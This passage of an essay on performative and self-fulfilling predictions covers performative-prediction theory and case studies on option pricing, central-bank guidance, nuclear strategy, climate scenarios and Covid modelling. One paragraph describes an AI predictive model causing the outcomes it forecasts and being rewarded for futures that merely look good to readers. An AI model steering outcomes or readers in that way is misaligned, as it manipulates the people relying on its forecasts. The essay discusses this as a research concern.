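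Palacio-Vera asks whether a forecaster could manage with less knowledge, and finds that the answer depends on how people respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run.

People can eventually make a forecast come true without fully believing it, if they correct their own expectations gradually. In the traffic example, suppose the forecast is an even split, but drivers expect 60 per cent to take road A, so only 40 per cent do. If they correct their expectation by a quarter of the error each day, it falls to 55 per cent, then 52.5, and approaches 50. If they correct it by the whole error, it swings between 60 and 40 per cent indefinitely, and the forecast never comes true.

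If people do what they expect others to do, many different public forecasts can be correct. Suppose all of a bank's depositors behave this way and believe an economist's forecast. The economist could predict that 10 per cent or 70 per cent of them will withdraw their money, and either forecast would be right. The economist needs credibility but hardly any knowledge of the bank. A correct public forecast may even be possible where a correct private one is not, because without an announcement nobody can tell what depositors will expect each other to do.

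The 1954 proof doesn't show how to choose among several correct forecasts. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations*, a 2018 study of economic models, notes that economists ran into this problem as soon as they applied rational expectations to models in which today's outcome depends on forecasts of later ones. A forecaster who can make any of several forecasts come true is partly deciding the outcome, much as a company director does when predicting the company's plans.

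*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the same concern about AI systems trained to predict. If investors trade on a model's forecasts of share prices, and the model accounts for this, it could predict a fall that comes true because the prediction causes a sell-off. Rejecting any prediction that looks bad, in order to prevent this, would reward the model for finding futures that merely look good to whoever reads the prediction. Each investor may also still have good reason to sell, even if all of them would prefer the price not to fall.

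Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found another limit. Unless forecasters base the public prediction on only a very narrow class of data, there may be no statistically correct prediction to publish, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a more philosophical critique, argues that Simon's argument depends mainly on a claim about society, because the theorem applies only if people's reactions form a definite, continuous response. This seems right, but Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts are impossible still fails if there is even one realistic case in which they are possible. An election poll that came true might be enough to show this without the theorem. The critique matters more for people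 who take the theorem as a reason to trust a particular forecast.

### Rules that learn from data they helped to produce

Most forecasters don't know how people will respond and can't solve the equation. They publish, collect new data and update their models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a theory of what happens when forecasters do this. Performative prediction is the mathematical study of predictions that change the data they are later tested on. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

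The theory concerns prediction rules, which turn facts about each case into a forecast. A rule is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower error on the data produced by using the first rule. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is at least as low as any other rule's error on the data that rule would produce. Error usually means squared error, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all cases.

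Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each coin has a plus or a minus sign. Without the forecast's influence, a plus coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ. The rule forecasts a probability of 0.5 + θ for plus coins, which raises their chance of heads by εθ, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Minus coins are the mirror image, so the argument can be followed with plus coins alone.

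Let μ be 0.09 and ε be 0.4. If a forecaster starts by predicting 50 per cent, 59 per cent of plus coins will land heads. Updating the forecast to 59 per cent raises the share of heads to 62.6 per cent, and updating it again raises the share to about 64 per cent. The updates settle at 65 per cent, where the forecast matches the outcome. In general, this stable rule satisfies θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε), which here is 0.15, or 15 percentage points above 50 per cent.

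The optimal rule instead minimises the squared error, which is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.45, so the rule is to predict heads with a probability of 95 per cent. Only 77 per cent of the coins then land heads, so the forecast is 18 points too high. Its squared error is still lower than the stable rule's, at about 0.210 compared with 0.228, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coins more predictable.

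Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce error. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means pushing the data towards something easier to predict. If the coins stayed as they are under the stable rule, raising the forecast from 65 to 95 per cent would increase the squared error by 0.090. But the new forecast also changes the coins, which lowers the error by 0.108, so the error falls by 0.018 overall even though the forecast fits the old data worse.

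Steering can be harmless with coins, but making the world more predictable does not necessarily make it better. An economist who caused a run that no bank could survive could forecast bank failures almost perfectly. Rewarding forecasters only for accuracy could therefore give them a reason to want outcomes that nobody else wants.

The threshold example shows the same difference with higher stakes. The table applies each policy to 900 similar banks.

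| Published risk | Banks that fail | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for 400 banks and 0.299 for 500 | 270 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 for every bank | 45 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 for every bank | 450 | 0.45 |

Publishing 0.3 for every bank is performatively optimal. In this example, it also happens to be the safest policy in the table. But it isn't stable. After a year, the economist will see that only 5 per cent of the banks failed and that a forecast of 0.05 would have fitted the data better. If the economist switches to 0.05, the regulator will stop rescuing banks and half of them will fail.

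Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating leads to a stable rule if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule and the measure of error penalises departures from the best rule strongly enough. In the coin example, each update removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to the stable rule. If either condition fails, the updates may never settle. A threshold violates the first condition, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can switch the rescue on or off.

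A stable rule may still predict poorly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable rule has the highest error of any available rule, and ordinary updating leads straight to it. They compare stability to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions repeated and never contradicted. The case is artificial, and stable and optimal rules can also be close together, but a forecaster can't tell which situation applies from the rule's own data alone.

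Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why it is harder to check that a rule is optimal than that it is stable. A forecaster can check stability by collecting the data the rule produces and seeing whether updating the rule on that data changes it. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every other rule would have produced. A navigation company might be able to find out by trying different rules on different days. But a finance ministry could learn how banks respond to a false alarm only by raising one, which few ministers would agree to do.

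### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo returned to Morgenstern's question and dropped the assumption that people respond continuously to the forecast. A forecaster can efficiently find calibrated predictions however people react to them, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the banks with a published risk of 40 per cent fail. The forecasts can also be calibrated separately for different groups, such as small and large banks.

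The method treats forecasting as a game of many rounds against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. In each round, the forecaster reviews past errors in similar cases and raises the next forecast if outcomes were higher than forecast, or lowers it if they were lower. If the errors go in both directions, the forecaster searches for the level at which they balance. After n rounds, the forecaster has n slightly different rules and picks one at random for each new case.

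The random choice serves the same purpose as the mixture of 0.3 and 0.299 in the threshold example. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases roughly halves the error. In many settings the calculation is about as easy as it would be if nobody reacted to the forecasts.

The theorem's conditions suit some experts better than others. The forecast can change the outcome, but it must not change the facts the forecaster bases it on, so the theorem doesn't apply if banks start rearranging their accounts to improve their scores. The way people respond to forecasts must stay the same from one round to the next. The forecaster also needs many cases, such as a lender's thousands of borrowers. An adviser who warns a minister about one banking crisis has too few.

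Perdomo also warns that calibrated forecasts can be useless. Suppose an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a figure very slightly above it will be right on average, because the event then happens half the time.

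These forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes, because they barely change while the event sometimes happens and sometimes doesn't. Their squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast can produce in this example. If the forecaster always predicted 0, the event would happen only 1 per cent of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01. For yes-or-no events like this one, Perdomo proves that suitably calibrated forecasts are also performatively stable, so the forecaster would find no reason in the data to change them. An observer might conclude that the forecasts were very good and had no influence.

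### The prestige loop

A forecaster can also gain a reputation for accuracy by being influential. A trusted forecast has more influence on the outcome, and if it is self-fulfilling, that influence brings the outcome closer to the forecast. People then trust the forecaster more the next time. Henshel developed this idea as the "prestige loop", and *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (Aligica, 2009) treats it as the key concept in Henshel's work on predictions that change what they predict.

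In a simple model of the feedback loop, the outcome is y = (1 − b)y0 + bP. Here y0 is the outcome without a forecast, P is the published forecast, and b is the forecaster's credibility, from 0 if nobody believes the forecast to 1 if everybody does.

Suppose 20 per cent of a bank's depositors would withdraw their money anyway, and an economist wrongly forecasts that 60 per cent will. If the forecast's credibility is 0.25, the outcome is 15 + 15 = 30 per cent, an error of 30 points. If its credibility is 0.75, the outcome is 5 + 45 = 50 per cent, and the error falls to 10 points, although the economist understands the bank no better. In general, the error is (1 − b) times the gap between the forecast P and the outcome without a forecast y0, where b is credibility, so it disappears if everybody believes the forecast.

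A rival economist with no followers might have worked out correctly that 20 per cent would withdraw if nobody acted on a public forecast. When 50 per cent do, the rival's figure is 30 points too low, and the rival looks like the worse forecaster.

The loop needs some initial trust to start. If people stop listening to anyone who misses by more than 20 points, the mistaken economist needs a credibility of at least 0.5 to keep an audience after the first forecast. Some forecasters earn that trust through a good record, and others get it from an official post. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, notes that well-known market forecasters gain credibility by investing their own money in line with their predictions. This shows that they are sincere, but it also gives them a conflict of interest, since they profit if other investors follow them.

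The loop runs in reverse for self-defeating forecasts. In the earlier bank example, where a warning leads the owners to add capital, the response becomes 0.6 − 0.5bP once credibility, b, is included. An economist who ignores this response and publishes 0.6 will be wrong by 7.5 percentage points if credibility is 0.25, and by 22.5 points if it is 0.75. People will then trust the economist less, because the owners' response made the forecast wrong. The owners will add less capital after the next warning, which will be more accurate because more of the banks will fail.

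## When have experts in advisory roles changed the system they studied?

Historians of real markets, arsenals and climate policies have to infer what would have happened without a forecast, whereas the writer of an invented example can state it. Biggs counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and any claim that experts changed what they studied should face the same test. Scholars have made such claims about option traders, central bankers, nuclear strategists and climate modellers, with very different amounts of evidence.

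### Option pricing in Chicago

In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who described the self-fulfilling prophecy, published a theory of what options should cost. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year. Their theory changed the market as a tool, the last of the four routes from a study to its subject, rather than as advice. The economists had this effect without holding any official post, although Black sold traders printed sheets of calculated prices.

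A small example shows how the theory works. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 next month, and an option gives the right to buy it then for $100. The option will be worth either $10 or nothing. Now suppose an investor puts in $5, borrows $45 without interest and buys half a share. The half-share will be worth $55 or $45, so after repaying the loan the investor will also have either $10 or nothing. The option should therefore cost $5, because at any other price traders could buy whichever was cheaper, the option or the half-share with its loan, sell the other and make a profit without risk. The option's price depends on the size of the share's possible moves, not on the chance that it will rise. If the share could reach $120 or $80, the same reasoning would give a price of $10.

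Black, Scholes and Merton extended this reasoning to prices that move continuously. Traders can look up every number their formula needs except the share's volatility, which measures how widely its price swings. They can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that an option's market price implies. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same day should imply the same volatility, even if they let their holders buy at different prices. Economists used this as the formula's main test.

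The Black-Scholes formula did not fit option prices especially well at first. In *An Equation and Its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) recounts that Black and Scholes checked it against a broker's diaries from the older New York options market and found only an approximate fit, with sellers generally getting higher prices than the formula gave. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices on the Chicago exchange were even further from the formula's. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between the formula's prices and Chicago's had become too small to matter economically.

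*Implied Binomial Trees* (Rubinstein, 1994) measured how well the Black-Scholes formula fit later option prices by comparing pairs of options that differed only in the price at which the holder could buy. For each pair, Rubinstein found the volatility at which the formula's percentage error was the same size for both options. No other volatility could bring both errors below that size.

| Period | Options | Fit with the formula |
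|---|---|---|
| Before traders widely used it | New York market and early Chicago exchange | Approximate, and worse in Chicago |
| 1976–78 | 30 large companies' shares | Error of about 2 per cent |
| 1986 | S&P 500 share index | 0.7 per cent |
| 1987 | S&P 500 share index | 1.6 per cent |
| 1988 | S&P 500 share index | 7.0 per cent |
| 1992, to August | S&P 500 share index | 15.3 per cent |

The rows from 1986 onwards use the same kind of option and the same method, so they measure the decline well. The earlier improvement is less certain, because the first tests used other methods and the 1976–78 figure is for options on single shares. The raw data were also messy. Rubinstein once found the same option on Polaroid shares trading at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price apparently stayed at $37.50. He used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading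 day.

There is good evidence of how the formula could have moved prices. Traders used Black's sheets to find options that were expensive compared with others on the same share, then sold those and bought the cheaper ones, which pushed both prices towards the formula's values. The theory also helped make its own assumptions true. Black and Scholes had assumed that investors could buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which American rules prohibited. The authorities later let options dealers do so, provided they held close to the amount of shares that would limit their risk according to the theory. The exchange's lawyer recalled that regulators stopped associating options with gambling once economists could present the trade as efficient pricing.

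MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, classifies such effects as kinds of performativity. Generic performativity means only that people outside universities, such as traders or regulators, use a piece of economics, and it becomes effective performativity if their use makes a difference. Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, makes the economy more like the theory, and counterperformativity makes it less so. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something, such as "I apologise". Maki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects that saying "I apologise" is itself the apology, whereas a formula can only cause prices to change. The objection is fair, but causal effects are still what matter for reflexivity.

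Barnesian performativity resembles a self-fulfilling forecast, except that nobody has to believe the theory. Traders who follow a printed price sheet move prices even if they think the economics behind it is nonsense. MacKenzie also argues that not just any formula would have worked. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, traders who relied on the formula would have lost money to those who didn't, and traders would soon have stopped using it.

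The formula may simply have been correct, and traders may have taken a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that it stopped fitting after 19 October 1987, when futures contracts on the S&P 500 index fell by 29 per cent in a day. If prices moved as the formula assumes, the probability of such a fall would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 160. Afterwards, traders priced protection against another crash much higher. In 1986, index options with different strike prices had implied volatilities of roughly 17 to 18.5 per cent. By 1992 the range was about 12.5 to 19 per cent, and Rubinstein attributed the wider range to "crash-o-phobia".

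The crash may be an example of counterperformativity. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a technique based on option theory that required them to sell as prices fell. If those sales deepened the crash, using the theory helped destroy the conditions in which it had worked. Economists still disagree about how much the sales contributed.

The formula's failure after 1987 shows that it was not a permanent truth about options, but prices might still have moved towards it in the 1970s even if nobody had used it. Trading costs were falling, and a busy exchange had replaced a small informal market. In *Option markets and implied volatility*, Mixon (2009) found that nineteenth-century traders priced options much as modern traders do, and that the pattern seen after 1987 already existed. But the general level of prices is much closer to the formula now than it was in the nineteenth century.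 Mixon attributes the growth in trading mainly to the exchange and to a lesser extent to the formula.

In *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency before Black, Scholes and Merton*, Chambers found that commodity options between the world wars were no more mispriced than modern ones. The Economic History Society's *Did efficient options pricing lead or follow the development of the Black-Scholes-Merton model* describes some of the evidence, including the tin and copper options that the economist John Maynard Keynes traded in the 1920s. So in at least one market, traders could get close to the Black-Scholes-Merton formula's prices decades before the formula existed. MacKenzie's claim still holds for Chicago, where early prices did not fit the formula, but the formula probably helped traders reach sooner, and more precisely, a kind of pricing they could have reached by other means.

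### Central banks

Economists who run central banks set the interest rates they used to study. Ben Bernanke, who studied the Great Depression as a professor at Princeton, chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Mervyn King, a former professor at the London School of Economics, ran the Bank of England for most of that period. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that economists had "bent reality (at least somewhat) to fit their models".

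One idea went from academic journals into policy within about a decade. Paul Krugman in 1999, and Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford in 2003, argued that a central bank that had cut its interest rate almost to zero could still stimulate the economy by promising to keep rates at zero for longer than conditions would otherwise require. The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008. In August 2011, its rate-setting committee said it expected to keep rates exceptionally low until at least mid-2013, and in January 2012 it changed the date to late 2014.

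A central bank's announcement about future interest rates can be a forecast or a promise. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) call such guidance Delphic if it only forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response, and Odyssean if it binds the bank to a course of action, as Odysseus had his crew bind him to the mast. If the economy had recovered strongly in 2013, a committee that had given Delphic guidance could have raised rates early without breaking its word, while one that had given Odyssean guidance would have had to leave them at zero.

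A central bank's promise to keep interest rates low after a recovery is meant to help the economy before the bank has to keep it. Once the economy has recovered, the bank would rather raise rates to prevent inflation, and investors who foresee this may not believe the promise. The bank cannot bind itself to keep its word, so it has to rely on its reputation.

Campbell and colleagues measured the effect of guidance by looking at how financial markets moved on the days of the committee's statements. They separated surprises about the current interest rate from surprises that changed only the rates investors expected later. Between 1990 and mid-2007, a statement that raised the rate expected a year ahead by one percentage point raised yields on two-year and five-year government bonds by about 0.7 points and yields on long-term corporate bonds by about a third of a point. Surprises about the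 current rate had no detectable effect on the corporate yields. From August 2007 to the end of 2011, the same increase in the expected rate raised the government yields by 0.7 to 0.9 points and the corporate yields by about 0.6.

Because these changes happened within a day, other economic news is unlikely to explain most of them. But the later estimates leave out the committee's March 2009 announcement that it would buy large quantities of bonds. Although the ten-year government yield then fell by 0.51 points, as intended, investors also came to expect higher interest rates over the following year, apparently because they thought the recovery would come sooner.

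Campbell and colleagues compared the Federal Reserve's statements with monthly predictions from about 50 private forecasters. Between 1994 and mid-2007, guidance that raised expected rates by one point lowered unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters by 0.16 to 0.19 points. This was surprising, because higher rates discourage spending, so an unexpected promise of them should lead forecasters to predict more unemployment. In the researchers' view, the most likely reason was that forecasters thought the Federal Reserve knew something encouraging about the economy, which would make the guidance at least partly Delphic.

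Bauer and Swanson (2023) offer a simpler explanation in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*. Good economic news earlier in the month could lead the Federal Reserve to tighten policy and forecasters to lower their unemployment predictions, without either influencing the other. This is a serious objection because the forecasts came out monthly, so much could happen between them. It matters much less for the bond yields, which Campbell and colleagues measured over a single day.

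Campbell and colleagues also estimated a rule describing how the Federal Reserve normally reacts to inflation and unemployment. From 1996 to mid-2007, investors anticipated about 80 per cent of the Fed's departures from the rule at least one quarter ahead. This suggests that the Fed communicated well, but not that it had made a commitment, since a bank that behaves predictably can produce the same data as one that keeps its promises.

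Commitments may have mattered more later. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) compared actual outcomes with those a purely rule-based policy would have produced. They found that the rule would have done better in the first years after the crisis, but that from late 2011 the committee's Odyssean guidance seems to have raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to its target. The comparison depends on a model of the economy because outcomes under the rule can't be observed directly.

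Charles Evans, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and regularly attended the committee's meetings. In 2011 he had proposed that the committee promise to keep rates at zero until either unemployment fell below 7 per cent or expected inflation rose above 3 per cent. The 2012 paper found that such thresholds could help to limit inflation, and that December the committee adopted a version with thresholds of 6.5 per cent for unemployment and 2.5 per cent for expected inflation. Evans had a conflict of interest because he was studying a policy he had proposed.

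The professors' own influence is harder to judge. Central banks employ many economists, who could have passed the same research to a governor with no academic background. Jerome Powell, a lawyer and former investment banker, became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2018 and continued to use forward guidance. The ideas may therefore have mattered more than who held the post.

### Nuclear strategy

RAND, a research organisation in California that began as a US Air Force project after the Second World War, hired economists and mathematicians to study nuclear war. In 1954, a team under Albert Wohlstetter concluded that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force at its overseas bases. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly to refuel them, and the Air Force moved in that direction.

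Some of RAND's advisers then became decision-makers. In 1961, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put RAND's chief economist, Charles Hitch, in charge of the Pentagon's budget. Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen, who had also worked at RAND, took senior posts there. They brought methods for comparing the cost and effect of different weapons, and could now apply these methods to the forces they had studied from outside.

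Critics have argued that warnings from such analysts fed the arms build-up the analysts themselves feared. The best-known example is the "missile gap". In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after satellites photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies estimated that it had only 10 to 25 missiles in place. The United States still deployed just over 1,000 of its own by 1967.

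The estimate prompted an American response, but that response was not why the predicted Soviet missiles never appeared. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and the Soviet government waited for better ones. The forecast was wrong rather than self-defeating, and if it changed either country's arsenal, it was the American one.

McNamara himself gave the best evidence for that effect. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that the United States had more missiles than it had planned or needed. In 1961, officials had known that the Soviet Union could build a large force but not whether it would, so they built extra missiles in case it did. With better information, he said, they would have built fewer. He also described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's preparations prompted the other's. By then the Soviet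 Union was building rapidly, and it overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970.

RAND's analysts may bear less responsibility for the American missile build-up under Kennedy than this account suggests. Intelligence agencies produced the estimates of a missile gap with the Soviet Union. RAND mainly showed that American forces were vulnerable, and a country can reduce that vulnerability by protecting the weapons it already has, for example in underground silos or submarines, without building thousands more. Kennedy's officials knew by late 1961 that the gap did not exist, before they had settled the final size of the missile force. Pressure from Congress and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles than McNamara approved, could explain much of the build-up. Inside the Pentagon, Enthoven's analysts often argued for limits, on the grounds that each additional missile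 would add less to deterrence than the last.

*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) used the Pentagon's own forecasts to dispute the action-reaction theory. Through much of the 1960s, officials underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and even the top of their range was usually too low. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic weapons fell. If exaggerated forecasts had been driving an arms race, one would expect overestimates and rising spending. Wohlstetter was defending a field he had helped to create, and his data are of little use for judging the years before 1962, when the exaggeration was greatest. But they make it hard to blame overestimates for the whole build-up.

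The Soviet side of the loop is the least certain. The Soviet government had several reasons to build more missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American advantage was plain. Showing that RAND's work contributed would require evidence that the work enlarged the American force and that Soviet leaders would have built fewer missiles if that force had been smaller.

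### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Climate modellers use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate, to build scenarios of how the world could meet a temperature target. Many of these modellers also write the mitigation reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. They therefore both build the scenarios and advise on the results.

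In the 2000s, modellers began to include bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, a technology that hardly existed. Power stations would burn plants, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. Because the plants would have taken that carbon from the air as they grew, the process could remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted. In *Betting on Negative Emissions*, Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014) reported that 101 of the 116 scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C in the IPCC's latest assessment relied on such negative emissions. They warned that nobody knew whether the technology could work on the necessary scale.

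The way the models calculated costs favoured removing carbon dioxide later over cutting emissions now. Most models find the cheapest way to meet a target over the whole century, and count future costs as smaller than present ones. At a typical discount rate of 5 per cent a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in 60 years' time counts as a cost of only about $11 today, so a model will select that over an immediate cut costing $50. At a rate of 1 per cent, the future removal counts as about $110 and the immediate cut is cheaper.

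Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The Politics of Anticipation*, argue that by including large-scale carbon removal in widely used scenarios, modellers made an untested technology seem plausible and ambitious targets appear still achievable. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement they adopted the aim of balancing emissions with removals in the second half of the century. Many countries have since set net-zero targets, which also allow removals to offset some emissions.

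Ottmar Edenhofer, a modeller who helped lead the IPCC's work on mitigation, and his colleague Jan Minx gave the modellers' side in *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values* (2014). They compared scientists to mapmakers, who explore possible routes and their consequences, and policymakers to navigators, who choose between them. On this view, a scenario with carbon removal shows that the target could be met at a certain cost if the technology worked, but it doesn't recommend the technology or predict that anyone will build it. Modellers have since published pathways that rely much less on removal, for instance by assuming that people use less energy.

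This seems a fair account of what the modellers intended, but people may have used the map differently. A minister who learns that 101 of 116 routes involve carbon removal may conclude that it is almost unavoidable. The count doesn't support that conclusion, because the scenarios weren't a random sample of possible futures. They came from a limited number of models that often shared assumptions about costs.

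Governments also influenced modellers. Politicians had already chosen the 2°C target and wanted to know how to reach it. The IPCC estimated that, from 2011, the world could emit about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a good chance of meeting the target. Emissions were then close to 40 billion tonnes a year, which would use up that allowance in about 25 years. The longer governments delayed cutting emissions, the more carbon dioxide people would have to remove later, whatever modellers thought of the technology for removing it.

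Even if the scenarios changed what governments said, they have had little visible effect on the technology. Many of the pathways need it to remove billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year later this century, but by the early 2020s projects were capturing only about 2 million tonnes a year from bioenergy, so the pathways have not been self-fulfilling. A more worrying possibility is that expecting future removal made it easier to postpone emissions cuts, which would make the pathways harder to follow. To show this, researchers would need to find governments that would have cut emissions faster if the models had left removal out. Governments also had many other reasons to delay, including the cost of cutting emissions and opposition from voters and fossil-fuel companies.

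### Which case has the strongest evidence?

The central-bank case has the strongest causal evidence, but only for the narrow claim that the Federal Reserve's words moved interest rates. Researchers have shown this by comparing bond yields just before and after many of its statements. These comparisons do not show that the economy would have developed differently if fewer professors had run central banks.

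Option pricing comes second. The mechanism is clear, and researchers measured prices both while the formula fitted and after it stopped fitting. But they have no similar exchange that opened in 1973 without the formula to show how far prices would have moved anyway.

The nuclear case is third because of McNamara's testimony. He had the authority to decide, and he said that better information would have led to a smaller force. But he was explaining his own decisions several years later, and his account is stronger evidence for the influence of the intelligence estimates than for that of RAND's analysis.

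Of the four cases, carbon removal has the weakest evidence of expert influence. The documents show how the idea spread from models to IPCC reports, and the Paris Agreement has a similar logic, but no government has given testimony comparable to McNamara's. The effect may still be larger than in the other three cases, since weak evidence doesn't mean the effect was small.

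## How can advice be judged if following it prevents what it predicted?

When a government acts on a warning, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had ignored the warning. On 16 March 2020, for example, modellers at Imperial College London released *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded to the virus. A week later the country was in lockdown, and the deaths that followed stayed far below that figure. The death toll alone does not show whether the modellers exaggerated or their advice worked.

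### What Report 9 forecast

The Imperial model simulates individual people, who can catch the virus at home, at school, at work or elsewhere in the community. The researchers assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. They also assumed an infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, of 0.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. They then compared three responses:

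- With no action, 81 per cent of people catch the virus, 510,000 die, and demand for intensive care peaks at more than 30 times the supply.
- Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it. In the best version, people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine, and people over 70 reduce their contacts. About 250,000 people die, and demand for intensive care is still eight times what hospitals could provide.
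- Suppression reduces infections until each infected person infects fewer than one other. Everyone reduces their contacts, people with symptoms isolate, and either households quarantine, schools close, or both. Between 5,600 and 120,000 people die over two years, depending on the measures, how early they start and how fast the virus spreads.

Ferguson and colleagues made conditional forecasts, which describe what will happen if a government takes a stated action and if it doesn't. They called the no-action case unlikely and concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", although they had not weighed its economic or ethical implications.

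### The modellers and the decision

Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, was both a university researcher and an adviser. He sat on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the main body advising the British government on the pandemic, and on several other official committees. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that government bodies had formally or informally requested much of his team's work, but that he never spoke to a minister during the pandemic. In his *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he accepted that he and another SAGE modeller were "not independent from the work we were presenting".

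At a SAGE meeting on 13 March, Ferguson asked health service officials whether hospitals could cope with a mitigated epidemic, and they said no. The next day he sent the government slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he believes ministers saw them on 15 March. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and asked households where anyone had symptoms to stay at home. Two days later it announced that schools would close, and on 23 March it imposed a mandatory lockdown. The strictest policy in Report 9 was closer to the measures announced between 16 and 20 March than to the lockdown.

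By October 2023, more than 230,000 UK death certificates mentioned Covid-19, according to the Inquiry's lead counsel, quoted in Trust the Evidence's *The Return of the Covid Inquiry* (2023).

### Why the death toll can't test the no-action forecast

The 230,000 deaths occurred over more than three years that included lockdowns, vaccines and new variants of the virus. The forecast of 510,000 was for an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour. It could be correct whether 5,000 or 400,000 people died in the actual epidemic. Only a toll above 510,000 would have been informative, by suggesting that the forecast was too low.

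Suppose one model forecasts 500,000 deaths without action and 40,000 with it, while another forecasts 100,000 and 40,000. The government acts and 40,000 people die. Both models correctly forecast the deaths under the chosen policy, but their estimates of how many lives it saved differ by 400,000. The death toll can't show which estimate is right, because nobody observed how many people would have died without action.

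Report 9 forecast 510,000 deaths if no action was taken. Van Basshuysen and colleagues distinguish this from a self-defeating forecast. It can still be correct after people act on it, because their action only changes which of the stated conditions applies. If the report had forecast 510,000 deaths unconditionally, acting on it would have made the forecast false.

Critics can still challenge the assumptions behind the figure. Forecast deaths rise in proportion to the infection fatality rate, so the researchers' own range for that rate implies anything from about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that official presentations tended to overstate the risk from Covid and understate the risk from the measures against it. It also criticises the neglect of most differences between individuals. People with many contacts tend to catch a virus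 early and become immune, which slows the epidemic, so a model that treats people as too similar will usually overestimate how many would eventually catch the virus.

### Which parts of the report could be tested

Researchers could check several of the report's assumptions within months, and Ferguson's statements compare many of them with later evidence.

| Assumption | Report 9 | Later evidence |
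|---|---|---|
| Infection fatality rate | 0.9 per cent | Close to this in Britain's first wave |
| Infections needing hospital care | 4.4 per cent | About 3 per cent |
| People each case infects at first | 2.0 to 2.6 | About 2.8 to 3 |
| Time for the epidemic to double | 3.8 to 5 days | 3.7 to 4.2 days |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 10 days | Substantially shorter |
| Children's chance of infection | Same as adults' | Lower for children under 14 |

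Ferguson has a conflict of interest in assessing his own report, but he acknowledges errors in both directions. The virus spread faster than in the central forecast, and patients needed less hospital care.

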